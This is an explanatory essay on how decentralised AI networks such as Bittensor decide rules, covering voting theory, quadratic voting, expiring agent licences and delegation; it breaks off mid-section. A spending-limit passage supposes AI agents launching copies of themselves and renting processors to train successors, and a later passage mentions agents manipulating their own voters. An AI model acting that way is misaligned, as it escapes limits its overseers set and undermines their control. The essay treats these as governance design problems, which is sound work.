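# Voting, delegation and veto in decentralised AI networks whose capabilities change

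## What has to be decided, and what the classical theory assumes

A decentralised AI network is a system in which independent parties jointly train, run or evaluate AI models under shared rules, with no single owner meant to be in charge. Some lend computing power, others check the results or put up money, and software pays them. Many of these networks keep their accounts on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers, and pay in tokens, which are digital coins that people can trade.

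Since no owner can give orders, the participants need a procedure for deciding what the network may do and for changing its rules. Clubs and cities have the same problem, and a large body of theory deals with it. An AI network differs in that the systems it governs gain abilities while the wording of the rules stays the same.

### One network and the people in it

Bittensor is a blockchain network made up of subnets, separate markets that each pay for one kind of AI work. In March 2026 the participants in Subnet 3 finished training a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it.

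Peers, which Bittensor calls "miners", supplied the computing power. The organisers expected each peer to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. A peer trained its own copy of the model for about twenty minutes, then uploaded a heavily compressed record of how that copy had changed. Every peer downloaded the same selection of these records, averaged them, and began the next round from the same updated model. At least 70 peers contributed at some point, but an average round used the work of only about 17, and the maximum was 20. Peers could join without permission, though the hardware requirement acted as a kind of admission rule.

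A validator, a participant who judges the miners' work, scored the updates. It applied each peer's update to the model and measured whether the model's prediction error fell on small samples of text. If the update helped more on other text than on the text assigned to that peer, the peer got a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. The best-scoring updates went into the shared model, and the organisers rescaled them so that no single update could dominate.

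The resulting model is respectable by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues were testing their own model, and they concede that the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, strangers with no common employer can evidently train a useful model together, though this one falls well short of the strongest systems of 2026.

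Token holders can stake their coins, which means locking them up behind a validator or a subnet in return for a share of its earnings. According to Bittensor's *The network*, a validator's influence over rewards depends on the stake behind it. The subnet's own tokens count in full, while TAO, the network's main coin, is multiplied by 0.18 when its holder has staked it in the central pool. A validator with 1,000 of each would carry a weight of 1,180. Each subnet also has an owner, who defines what work earns a reward. Learn Bittensor's *Protocol Participants* puts the owner's cut at 18 per cent of what the subnet pays out, and CVJ.CH, a Swiss outlet that covers digital assets, reports that miners and validators get 41 per cent each.

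None of these people, including the many independent suppliers and judges, can change the network's underlying code, which sets the rules they work under. That power belongs to the Triumvirate, three key-holders from the Opentensor Foundation, any two of whom can approve a change. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no on-chain voting today and that a planned system of wider review had not been deployed as of mid-2026. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the foundation has not published the key-holders' names. Staking influences where new coins go but gives no vote on upgrades.

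### The decisions

Software upgrades are the most general kind of decision, since an upgrade can alter everything else. Reward formulas are nearly as general. Examples include the figure of 0.18 and the validator's test for copied work. Changing either means that some participants earn more while others stop earning.

Admission covers who may take part and who must leave. A Bittensor subnet has 256 places by default, and when it is full, a newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial protection from removal has run out. Organisers can also open a network in stages. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller public run of an 8-billion-parameter model in which the organisers admitted only their own machines for the first 5,000 training steps and then let in the public.

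Spending decisions are familiar from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members govern a shared project or fund by voting with tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposals that DAO members vote on into technical changes, adjustments to parameters, and the use of funds. Usually members vote yes or no, and each token counts as one vote. This is stake-weighted voting, in which influence is proportional to the tokens a participant holds or locks up.

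AI networks also have to decide on permitted uses and on shutting a model down. Timing matters more for these decisions, because a later vote can restore an old reward formula but cannot recall a published model. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, released the model under an Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and use it. The network could stop paying people to improve that model, but anyone with a copy could keep running it. A vote on permitted uses therefore has to come before publication to bind anybody.

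Some decisions are also so small that they hardly look like governance. Partway through the Covenant run, fewer peers than expected were taking part, and the organisers held the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) steady for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Later, when progress stalled, they cut a related setting from 1 to 0.65. It is hard to imagine putting either choice to a vote, and any workable procedure has to let somebody make such decisions without one.

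### Three voters and a model

Suppose a miner, a token holder and a validator each have one vote on whether to publish a newly trained model, sell access to it, or retire it. The miner wants the credit that comes with publication, so ranks the options publish, sell, retire. The token holder wants revenue and hates giving the model away, so ranks them sell, retire, publish. The validator has found flaws and wants the model retired or, failing that, open for everyone to inspect, so ranks them retire, publish, sell.

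If the three voters compare the options two at a time, publishing beats selling by two votes to one, selling beats retiring by two to one, and retiring beats publishing by two to one. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each voter's ranking is sensible and consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The network still has to decide, so suppose it votes first between publishing and selling the model, then between the winner and retiring it. This procedure is a *social choice function*, a rule that turns everyone's stated preferences into one collective decision. If everyone votes honestly, publishing beats selling but loses to retiring, so the network retires the model.

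That is the miner's worst result. The miner can avoid it by voting for selling in the opening round, against its real preference. Selling then wins that round and later beats retiring, so the miner gets its middle option.

Economists describe this situation with three more terms. A participant's *type* is the private information that the procedure tries to draw out, here the ranking. A *mechanism* is the set of actions open to each participant together with the rule that turns those actions into an outcome and any payments. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's type truthfully is a best strategy, and the miner has just shown that the two-round vote is not. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, give the strict version of the condition. Write $\theta_i$ for participant *i*'s true type, $\hat\theta_i$ for any false report, $\theta_{-i}$ for whatever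 the others report, $o$ for the resulting outcome and $u_i$ for how much *i* values it. Then for every participant and every combination of reports,

$$u_i(\theta_i, o(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})) \ge u_i(\theta_i, o(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})).$$

The condition is that no one can ever do better by lying, whatever the others do. Under a weaker version, honesty only has to be best on average when the others are honest too.

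Human voters often miss chances like the miner's, or don't bother to work them out. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that software removes this accidental protection. Once an expert has written a program for strategic reporting, thousands of users can copy it.

### What the theorems allow

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked for something slightly different from a single choice. He wanted a rule that would rank all the options for the group, given each person's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions in their modern form:

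- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always yields a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No one person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no general method of ranking three or more options meets all five conditions, though majority voting does when there are only two.

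A network designer can give up one of the conditions, and the consequences depend on which. Stake-weighted majority voting breaks the fourth as soon as someone holds more than half the tokens, since that person is then a dictator in exactly Arrow's sense. A designer could instead relax the second condition, so that the group's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules left are ones in which a fixed set of people prevail whenever they agree, and each of them can block what the others want. A veto is therefore one of the few ways around Arrow's result, though not an especially democratic one.

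The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns the miner's trick of misreporting preferences. If a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings, at least three options can win, and no one person dictates the result, then some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting. This holds when voters may have any preferences and no money changes hands. It does not apply to majority votes between two options, where voters gain nothing by misreporting.

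Neither result applies to a single yes-or-no ballot, the kind common in DAOs. But the vote on the model consisted of two such ballots, and the outcome depended on their order. If the first ballot had been between selling and retiring, honest voters would have ended up publishing. Whoever frames the proposals and decides their sequence therefore has power over the outcome that does not appear in the vote count.

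Restricting the preferences helps more. If the options lie along a line, such as possible spending limits, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the network can ask everyone for their favourite and adopt the median. Nobody gains by lying, because a false answer either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from the liar's favourite.

Money offers another way out. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule asks each participant how much each option is worth to them, picks the option with the highest total, and charges each participant for the loss that their presence causes the others. If $v_j(x)$ is the value that participant *j* reports for option *x*, and $x^*$ is the option chosen, then participant *i* pays

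$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the best total the others could have had if *i* had not taken part, and the second is the total they get with *i* taking part. The values below, in tokens, are invented to fit the three rankings above.

| | Publish | Sell | Retire | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Token holder | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
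| Validator | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Publishing wins. Without the miner, the other two would have retired the model and enjoyed a total of 10. They now get 3, so the miner pays the difference of 7 and keeps a net gain of 2. The miner can't do better by lying. Its report doesn't affect the 10, so its payoff depends only on the sum of its own true value and the values the others report, and the rule maximises that sum when the miner reports honestly.

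If participants can pay, this rule permits a truthful choice among any number of options. The fees can't be returned in ways that depend on what each person reported, since that would spoil the incentive to be truthful. The rule also assumes quasilinear utility, which Conitzer and Sandholm think is quite unrealistic because it requires people to be neutral about risk, to ignore what happens to friends and enemies, and to value money separately from everything else about the outcome. Token networks can at least collect payments, which most elections can't. But a vote on an upgrade may move the price of the token in which participants pay, and then they can't value the money separately from the outcome.

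Another weakness arises when identities are easy to create. Suppose the miner registers twice and, under each false identity, reports a value of 20 for publishing. If either identity were removed, publishing would still win, so the miner pays nothing. Gaining influence by posing as several participants is called a Sybil attack, and a network open to anonymous participants is vulnerable to it.

### Four assumptions

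All these results take some things as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's problem arises only after someone has fixed the people and the options.

The classical theory assumes a fixed set of voters and a fixed set of options. The first assumption poorly describes Subnet 3, where at least 70 peers came and went but about 17 contributed to a typical round. Those who vote on a rule may not be the ones who work under it a month later. The second assumption fails when a new technique makes possible something that was not on the ballot.

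The classical theory assumes *known consequences*, though this assumption is easy to overlook. In the formula for incentive compatibility, participants value outcomes, and the mechanism delivers an outcome directly. Real voters choose a text, such as a clause or a piece of code, and have to guess what will happen under it.

The remaining assumption is *preferences that the decision does not alter*. Arrow openly took people's values as data, "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself" (as quoted on the site Quotewise). He knew that some economists thought this unrealistic, and he admitted that without it one can hardly say what makes one method of choosing better than another. He also required a rule to handle every combination of rankings, but this does not relax the assumption. It means the designer must allow for any preferences people might turn out to have,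 but not for preferences that change after the vote.

The impossibility results remain when these assumptions are dropped. According to the encyclopedia, if no good method exists for a single vote with fixed people and options, then presumably none exists for a series of votes in which they change. But the positive results are at risk, because they hold only under their conditions. Conitzer and Sandholm propose having a computer design a mechanism for the case at hand, which can sometimes get round Gibbard–Satterthwaite. The computer must, however, solve the design problem afresh for each new case, and if the mechanism uses neither payments nor chance, that problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every instance.

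### A spending limit that stays the same

Suppose a network runs ten AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and buy what they need. Its members want to limit what each agent may spend in a day without human approval. The validator will tolerate a total of 2,000 tokens a day at risk, the token holder 10,000 and the miner 50,000, so their preferred limits per agent are 200, 1,000 and 5,000. The members use the middle-number rule and all answer honestly. The network therefore adopts a limit of 1,000 tokens per agent, a collective decision with about as few complications as the theory allows.

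Later the agents become able to launch working copies of themselves, and soon there are a hundred. Each has a limit of 1,000 tokens a day, so the sum at risk is now 100,000 a day, twice what even the miner would accept. Nobody has edited the rule or changed their mind about risk. If the members voted again, their preferred limits would be 20, 100 and 500, and they would adopt 100.

Let the outcome be $g(r, c)$, where $r$ is the text of the rule and $c$ is what the agents can do. The members chose $r$ because they liked $g(r, c_0)$, the outcome given what the agents could do at the time. The agents' capabilities have since changed to $c_1$, so the same rule now produces $g(r, c_1)$, which the members never voted on.

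A limit covering all agents together would deal with the copies, but not with what the money can buy. An early agent might waste 1,000 tokens on useless data, while a more capable one might spend the same sum renting processors to train its own successor. The members could instead base the rule on effects, forbidding any purchase that materially increases an agent's power, but someone would have to judge which purchases do that and keep doing so as the agents improve.

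### Who should judge

The three positions on decision procedures are largely different answers to that problem. Supporters of direct voting would ask all participants, and ask them again when circumstances change. Supporters of delegation would leave the decision to people who have the time and knowledge to follow the technology, and who could be recalled. Others would let changes go ahead unless enough participants block them. This procedure, called *enact by default*, usually includes a *timelock*, a compulsory delay between the approval of a change and its execution, to give objectors time to act.

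Which of these looks best depends on four questions. Do the network's decisions and the AI systems it builds change what participants want, and if so, should their earlier or later wishes count? Can people deliberate fast enough to govern systems that may have changed before the vote closes? Can AI systems help participants understand and express their interests without steering them? If participants may use a rule to vote on replacing it, what stops those it favours today from keeping it permanently?

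## The case for asking all participants, and asking them repeatedly

Supporters of direct voting argue that participants notice problems a central committee would miss unless somebody reported them. A miner sees when a new reward formula pays people for copied work, and a user sees when an agent starts making odd purchases. Balietti and colleagues count this lack of information among the weaknesses of centralised institutions, arguing that when fewer people take part, those in charge know less and are more prone to groupthink.

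Condorcet's jury theorem offers a strong argument for trusting a majority. If a question has a right answer, each voter is right more often than not, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Three voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. With 101 voters who are each right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is correct about 98 per cent of the time.

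This argument weakens when voters all rely on the same announcement, because they then make the same mistake. It also weakens when one person knows far more than the rest. If two voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, a third who is right more than about 85 per cent of the time does better deciding alone than joining them in a majority vote.

The other argument is about consent, and it doesn't depend on voters being well informed. The members who set the spending limit had ten agents in mind, and nobody asked them again when the number reached a hundred. Supporters of repeated voting conclude that a permission should lapse after a fixed period, or when the system changes, unless participants renew it.

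If an agent's permission to run expires, those who want it to keep running have to assemble the support, whereas under an ordinary permanent rule objectors have to notice the problem, draft a proposal and assemble a majority.

### Three ways of counting

Suppose ten participants vote on whether an agent may buy its own computing power. Seven would each gain 1 token, and three would each lose 4. Under one person, one vote, the proposal passes seven to three, even though the losses total 12 tokens and the gains only 7. Equal votes prevent the rich from outweighing others, but they give no extra weight to those who stand to lose a lot.

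Under stake-weighted voting, the result depends on who holds the tokens, and a majority holder decides alone. Balietti and colleagues give the usual defence that token holders bear the financial consequences of their votes. Token holders also decide for themselves, whereas the owners of an ordinary company rely on managers who may neglect their interests. This defence is weaker in an AI network whose agents can harm people who hold no tokens.

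Token holdings are also a poor guide to knowledge. In *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, Tsoukalas and Falk (2018) modelled platforms that gather information from users through token-weighted votes. They found that this weighting generally discourages truthful voting and makes the platform less accurate, unless users are strategic enough to correct for the weights. Accuracy falls as holdings become more unequal.

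Quadratic voting tries to measure how much people care. Participants buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*². One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each additional vote is dearer than the last. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse a choice between two options. Let $u$ be what a voter gains if the proposal passes and loses if it fails, with a negative number for opponents. A voter who buys $v$ votes receives

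$$u\,\Psi(V) - v^2,$$

where $V$ is the vote total and $\Psi$ runs from −1 for a clear defeat to +1 for a clear win. The voter goes on buying until another vote would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when

$$2v = u\,E[\psi(V)].$$

Here $\psi$ is the slope of $\Psi$, so $E[\psi(V)]$ is the effect the voter expects one more vote to have on the result. If everyone expects the same effect, everyone buys votes in proportion to $u$, and the vote total has the same sign as the sum of everybody's gains and losses. In the example, the seven supporters and three opponents buy votes in the ratio of 7 to 12, so the proposal fails. Only a quadratic price has this property, because it alone makes the cost of the next vote rise in proportion to the number already bought.

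Lalley and Weyl show that the assumption that all voters expect the same effect is false in equilibrium. But they also prove that it is nearly true for almost everyone when there are many voters, and that the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. An exception can arise when opinion leans clearly to one side. Most people then buy very few votes, and a single extreme opponent may find it worthwhile to buy enough to overturn the result. The chance that the electorate includes such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

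The result holds if there are two options and many voters, each of whom knows what the outcome is worth to them. It also requires that these values stay within fixed limits and are drawn independently from a distribution everybody knows, and that the outcome shifts gradually around a tie. Token networks are likely to violate independence, because news that could move the token's price changes every holder's stake in the decision at once.

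### When the better-informed voter stays out

Miners know best what publication is worth to them. But whether an agent is safe to run is a question of fact on which some voters have better evidence than others, and quadratic prices can backfire on such questions. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows how, using a game with two voters.

Suppose two voters want the correct decision, which is worth 10 tokens to each of them. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Whoever buys more votes decides, and a tie leads to the bad outcome. If the less informed voter has already bought one vote, the better-informed voter can overrule it by buying two. This raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 tokens. At a flat price of 1 token per vote, two votes cost 2 tokens, so the better-informed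 voter buys them. At quadratic prices they cost 4, so the better-informed voter abstains and the less informed one decides.

Under both prices, there is also a better equilibrium in which the expert buys one vote and the other voter stays out, so quadratic prices make the bad result possible but not inevitable. Benhaim and colleagues argue that their finding still holds when a tie preserves the status quo, but it doesn't with these numbers. If the status quo is as likely to be right as wrong, the expert can force a tie with one vote and raise the chance of a correct decision from 60 to 75 per cent. That increase is worth 1.5 tokens, and the vote costs 1.

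Defenders can reply by separating facts from preferences. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) describes a procedure that first rewards participants for accurate forecasts, through a prediction market or a betting scheme, and then shows them the forecasts before they vote under a quadratic rule. Experts earn money for what they know and don't have to buy votes for their knowledge to affect the decision. The paper also proves a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best one. The forecasts do have to concern something people can check later, such as whether an agent lost treasury funds during the quarter. Whether the network had become too dependent on that agent would be hard to settle with a market.

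### A permission that expires

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) contains the most complete version of repeated consent. Its model governs one deployed AI agent by setting how much computing power the agent receives. The paper includes proofs about the model but does not report a trial of it.

They divide time into periods. Before each period the people affected by the agent can contribute a special governance currency, which the agent itself can't hold. Those who benefit from the agent contribute to authorise it, and those it harms contribute to halt it. Each side's support is

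$$S = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of person *i*. This is *quadratic aggregation*: adding the square roots of contributions and squaring the sum, so that many small backers count for more than one large backer. Write $S^+$ for support on the authorise side and $S^-$ for support on the halt side.

The agent runs only if $S^+$ reaches a quorum and $S^+ - S^-$ reaches a required margin. The margin is higher for an agent that is starting than for one that is already running, so that small shifts in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. An outside safety assessment must also have cleared the agent. If it passes, it receives computing power

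$$\beta = \min\big(\Gamma,\ \rho(S^+ - S^-)\big),$$

where $\rho$ converts net support into computing power and $\Gamma$ is a ceiling that the outside assessors set. More support buys a longer run, but no amount of support can raise the ceiling.

The network then issues a signed licence, which names the model, its computing budget and an expiry date. Chips with the right security features would check the licence locally and stop when the budget or the time runs out. The agent stops unless participants renew the licence, so nobody has to win a vote to shut it down. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the signing key has the real power, and suggest dividing the key among representatives of the participants or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent.

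If the agent runs, the contributions pay for its computing and oversight. If it doesn't, contributors get their money back, and those who gave early receive a bonus, which discourages people from waiting to see what others do. The deployer (the company or group that operates the agent) also posts a bond. If someone proves harm and the finding survives a challenge, the deployer forfeits the bond to the objectors who were harmed. The hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but people have to judge whether the agent did harm.

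In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters each give 4, so their support $S^+$ is (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector gives 36, so the opposition is 6² = 36. The objector contributes more than all five supporters together, yet support for the agent exceeds opposition by 64. Suppose the quorum is 50, the margin to start is 40 and the margin to continue is 20. The agent starts. If one supporter drops out before the next period, $S^+$ falls to 64 and the difference to 28, which is enough to continue but would not have been enough to start. If another drops out, $S^+$ falls to 36, below the quorum, and the agent stops.

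Setting a lower margin for continuing an agent than for starting one fits awkwardly with the argument from consent. An agent that has become much more capable since the last vote faces the easier test just when participants have the most reason to reconsider it. A network could apply the higher margin to every new model, since the licence names the model. But an agent can also gain abilities from new tools, or from running as many copies, while the model stays the same.

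The main theorem describes when the agent will start. Let $w_i$ be the most that person *i* would contribute, which is what the decision is worth to them minus any early bonus. Let $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ be the two sides' support if everyone gave that maximum. Then, in equilibrium, the agent starts exactly when $\Phi^+$ reaches the quorum and $\Phi^+ - \Phi^-$ reaches the starting margin. For either side,

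$$\Phi = n_{\text{eff}} \sum_i w_i,$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of backers. It equals 1 if one person provides everything and the full head count if everyone would give the same amount. In the example the supporters have 5 × 20 = 100 and the objector has 1 × 36 = 36.

The proof makes demanding assumptions, including that everyone knows what the decision is worth to everyone else and that an outside system has verified that each contributor is a distinct human being. Chandra and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that people will contribute up to the full value of the decision to them. They restrict the theorem to equilibria that no coalition would want to leave, which excludes the case where everybody waits for somebody else to pay. They treat the danger that the agent manipulates its own voters as an unsolved problem.

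Lalley and Weyl's efficiency result doesn't carry over to this model, although both use squares. In the example, the supporters value the agent at 20 in total, and the objector would lose 36. If all six bought votes in proportion to those values under quadratic voting, the objector would win. Quadratic aggregation lets the agent run because it gives weight to the number of backers as well as the strength of their feelings. That seems right if the objector is rich and gave 36 because it means little to them, but wrong if the agent threatens to ruin their livelihood. Voters can't tell which is the case from the contribution alone.

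Chandra and colleagues limit their claims to agents whose effects are mostly reversible and whose power depends on computing. An agent that manages a DAO's treasury fits well, while a general consumer chatbot doesn't, since the people it affects form no definite community. The safety ceiling covers catastrophic or irreversible harm, so participants who use this procedure choose what to run only from what the assessors have allowed.

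### One objector or four

Suppose four objectors each give 9 instead of one objector giving 36. Their total contribution is the same, but their support is (4 × 3)² = 144. This exceeds the supporters' 100, so the agent doesn't run. This result is intended, because four people who object should carry more weight than one.

But one objector who poses as four people and gives 9 under each name also gets 144. In general, someone who divides a contribution $c$ equally among $k$ identities gets support of $kc$. With a starting margin of 40, two identities are enough to stop the agent, since they yield 72 and leave a difference of 28. Supporters can do the same. Counting rules differ greatly in how much they reward this kind of Sybil attack. The table shows what a person with 36 tokens can achieve.

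| Rule | Under one name | Under four names |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 vote | 4 votes |
| Stake-weighted voting | 36 votes | 36 votes |
| Quadratic voting | 6 votes | 12 votes |
| Quadratic aggregation | 36 units of support | 144 units of support |

Stake-weighted voting is the only one of these rules that needs no identity checks, which is a large part of its appeal to networks where people take part under pseudonyms. Organisations that use quadratic voting check identities. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* lists such methods as government documents, scores that combine several credentials, proofs that an account belongs to a unique human, and membership rolls. A network can let anyone mine and check only its voters, but whoever runs the checks can then decide who votes.

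Even perfect identity checks would not prevent collusion. The objector could give three real people 9 tokens each and ask them to contribute on the halt side. All four identities would be genuine, and the result would still be 144. Chandra and colleagues leave both collusion and false identities to systems outside their model.

### A minority that loses every time

Repeated voting can make things worse for a permanent minority. If miners always outnumber validators, the validators will lose every vote and may reasonably stop taking part. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, studies rules that take earlier results into account. His example is five friends who eat out every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A weekly majority vote would always choose a French restaurant, though most people would think it fairer to choose French three times in five.

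Lackner gives each voter a weight that rises after a defeat and falls after a win. Under the rule he calls Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the greatest total weight wins each round. After each decision, everyone gains 1, and the winners then split equally a deduction equal to the number of voters. In a group of five friends, if the three who like French food win, each loses 5/3, and if the other two win, each loses 5/2.

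| Round | Weight for French | Weight for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | French |

After the fifth round, every weight returns to 1 and the cycle begins again. The subject of the vote can change each week, so a network could use the same weights to decide on a grant in one vote and a reward formula in the next.

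Lackner tests eight rules against three requirements. Groups with fixed opinions should win in proportion to their size. Decisions on which everyone agrees shouldn't affect later ones, since otherwise somebody could pad the agenda with them. And no voter should go without a win for longer than some fixed number of rounds. Only Perpetual Consensus meets all three. But its guarantee against long losing streaks is weak in a large electorate. Lackner proves a limit of (n² + 3n)/4 rounds for *n* voters, which is 10 rounds for five voters but 16,576 for a network with 256. A sizeable minority that votes together would normally wait far less.

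The rule counts every win equally, so the minority may get its way on a trivial matter and lose on an important one. Lackner doubts that fairness towards every minority is desirable in high-stakes politics when some opinions are harmful. The same doubt applies to AI networks, because a minority that wants to publish a dangerous model needs to win only once. Perpetual voting seems better suited to grants and reward formulas, where the losing side can recover in a later round.

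### Who turns up

In organisations governed by tokens, most people don't vote. Balietti and colleagues cite research that puts average participation in DAOs at 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary corporations. Another study they cite found that turnout had dropped to between 1 and 2 per cent of eligible voters. Voting power is also concentrated, with the largest voters controlling 76.2 per cent of it in an analysis of 342 DAOs.

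*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and token holdings of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using data up to September 2025. Of these, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of those, holders had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens. The paper also cites earlier research on Compound, a lending service, where on average as few as three voters cast most of the votes.

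Low turnout makes it cheaper to buy a result. Balietti and colleagues recount how, in 2024, a trader known as Humpy accumulated enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal that moved part of Compound's reserves into a vault the trader controlled. The proposal followed the voting rules, but much of the community regarded it as an attack.

One answer from defenders of direct voting is that bad rules keep people away. In 15 of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, holders can register only by locking up their tokens, so anyone who wants to be free to sell can't vote. A network can drop this requirement, but it would then lose one source of long-term incentives. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, which combines a model with voting data, finds that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth and that such incentives soften the effect. But Pahari and colleagues find that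 locking up tokens also concentrates voting power.

Another answer is that people who don't vote may be leaving the decision to those who know more. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) shows that this can be sensible when everyone wants the same outcome. But in its model, people with only moderate expertise keep voting even when there are many experts, and turnout in simple examples stays around 50 to 60 per cent. Such deference can't easily explain turnout of 6.3 per cent.

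A better answer is that licences expire, so if nobody votes on renewing an agent's licence, the quorum fails and the agent stops. This protects people who weren't paying attention, though it may also shut down an agent that everyone found useful. The quorum also doesn't guarantee broad support. In the example above, a single supporter who gave 50 would meet both the quorum and the starting margin if no objector took part.

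The most serious difficulty is that asking people repeatedly may wear them out. In *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, Tchuente (2026) studied 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10 per cent increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11 per cent more active voters, but beyond that point with only about 6 per cent more. In the median case, the three largest voters cast 89 per cent of the votes, and control was more concentrated when there were more proposals per active voter.

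Tchuente doesn't claim that the extra proposals caused this, since a dispute could produce both more proposals and a different mix of voters. His measure may even overstate participation in the busy DAOs, because it counts anyone who voted at least once in the quarter, and more proposals mean more chances to be counted. The figures are several years old and don't come from AI networks, but there is little reason to expect people to read proposals about AI agents more patiently than proposals about lending rates.

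Tired voters are also likely to rely on cues from the ballot. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes are linked to the proposal author's own choice and to an option's position on the ballot. Proposal authors may simply be good at recognising good options, but that would not explain the link with ballot position.

Supporters of direct voting can respond by holding fewer votes. If each of the ten agents in the spending example needed a separate licence every quarter, members would face ten proposals a quarter on licences alone, slightly more than the number at which participation began to lag in Tchuente's data. Members could instead renew the routine licences in a single vote and vote separately only on agents whose abilities had changed materially. Someone would then have to monitor all ten agents closely enough to identify those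 changes.

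## The case for delegating to those who can follow the changes

Supporters of delegation would leave that monitoring to people with the time and skill for it. Testing a new agent properly can take days, and if several hundred token holders each did it, they would mostly repeat one another's work. A holder can instead lend their vote to someone who follows the technology closely, such as a validator who tests every release.

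An elected board would save the same effort, but members usually have to wait for the next election to replace it, whereas a delegate can lose votes on any day. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026) describes how this works on a blockchain. Holders keep their tokens and hand over only the voting power, which shrinks automatically if they sell any tokens.

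The best argument for delegation is that delegates have expertise and holders can dismiss them quickly. Holders also have some chance of judging delegates well. Few holders can tell whether a new model is safe, but many can check whether a delegate's earlier warnings were right.

### How votes travel

In *liquid democracy*, each participant may vote directly or pass their vote to a delegate, who may pass it on. The participant may take the vote back at any time. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) counts algorithms among the possible delegates, and *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys early work on AI agents that take part in blockchain governance.

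One can draw the delegations as a directed graph, with a point for each participant and an arrow from each person who delegates to the person they chose. Nobody has more than one outgoing arrow. Those with none cast the ballots, and the weight $w_i$ of voter *i* is the number of people whose arrows lead to *i*, directly or through others, including *i*. With *n* participants, and $X_i$ equal to 1 if voter *i* supports a proposal and 0 if not, the proposal passes when

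$$\sum_i w_i X_i > \frac{n}{2}.$$

Suppose two miners delegate to a third miner, who delegates to a validator. Two token holders also delegate to the validator, and a user votes directly. The validator casts six of the seven votes, although only three people delegated to it directly. The first two miners may not know that the validator cast their votes.

If the validator then delegates to one of those two miners, the delegations form a cycle. Nobody in the cycle casts a ballot, so all six votes are lost. Many theorists regard such cycles as a defect, but Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, point out that people who run these systems often treat a delegation as a default that applies only when its owner doesn't vote. If anyone in the cycle does vote, that person's ballot can carry the others' votes.

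Participants may form circles of delegation on purpose. For example, three like-minded validators, A, B and C, might each vote in 30 per cent of ballots, independently of one another. A names B as default delegate, and B names C. If C names nobody, C's vote is lost 70 per cent of the time. If C names A, it is lost only when all three stay away, which happens 34 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if they tend to skip the same ballots, perhaps because they all find the subject too technical. Brill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, once nobody has reason to change delegate, every group of voters linked by delegations contains exactly one circle.

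### One good judge or many ordinary ones

Suppose three voters must decide whether an agent is safe, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

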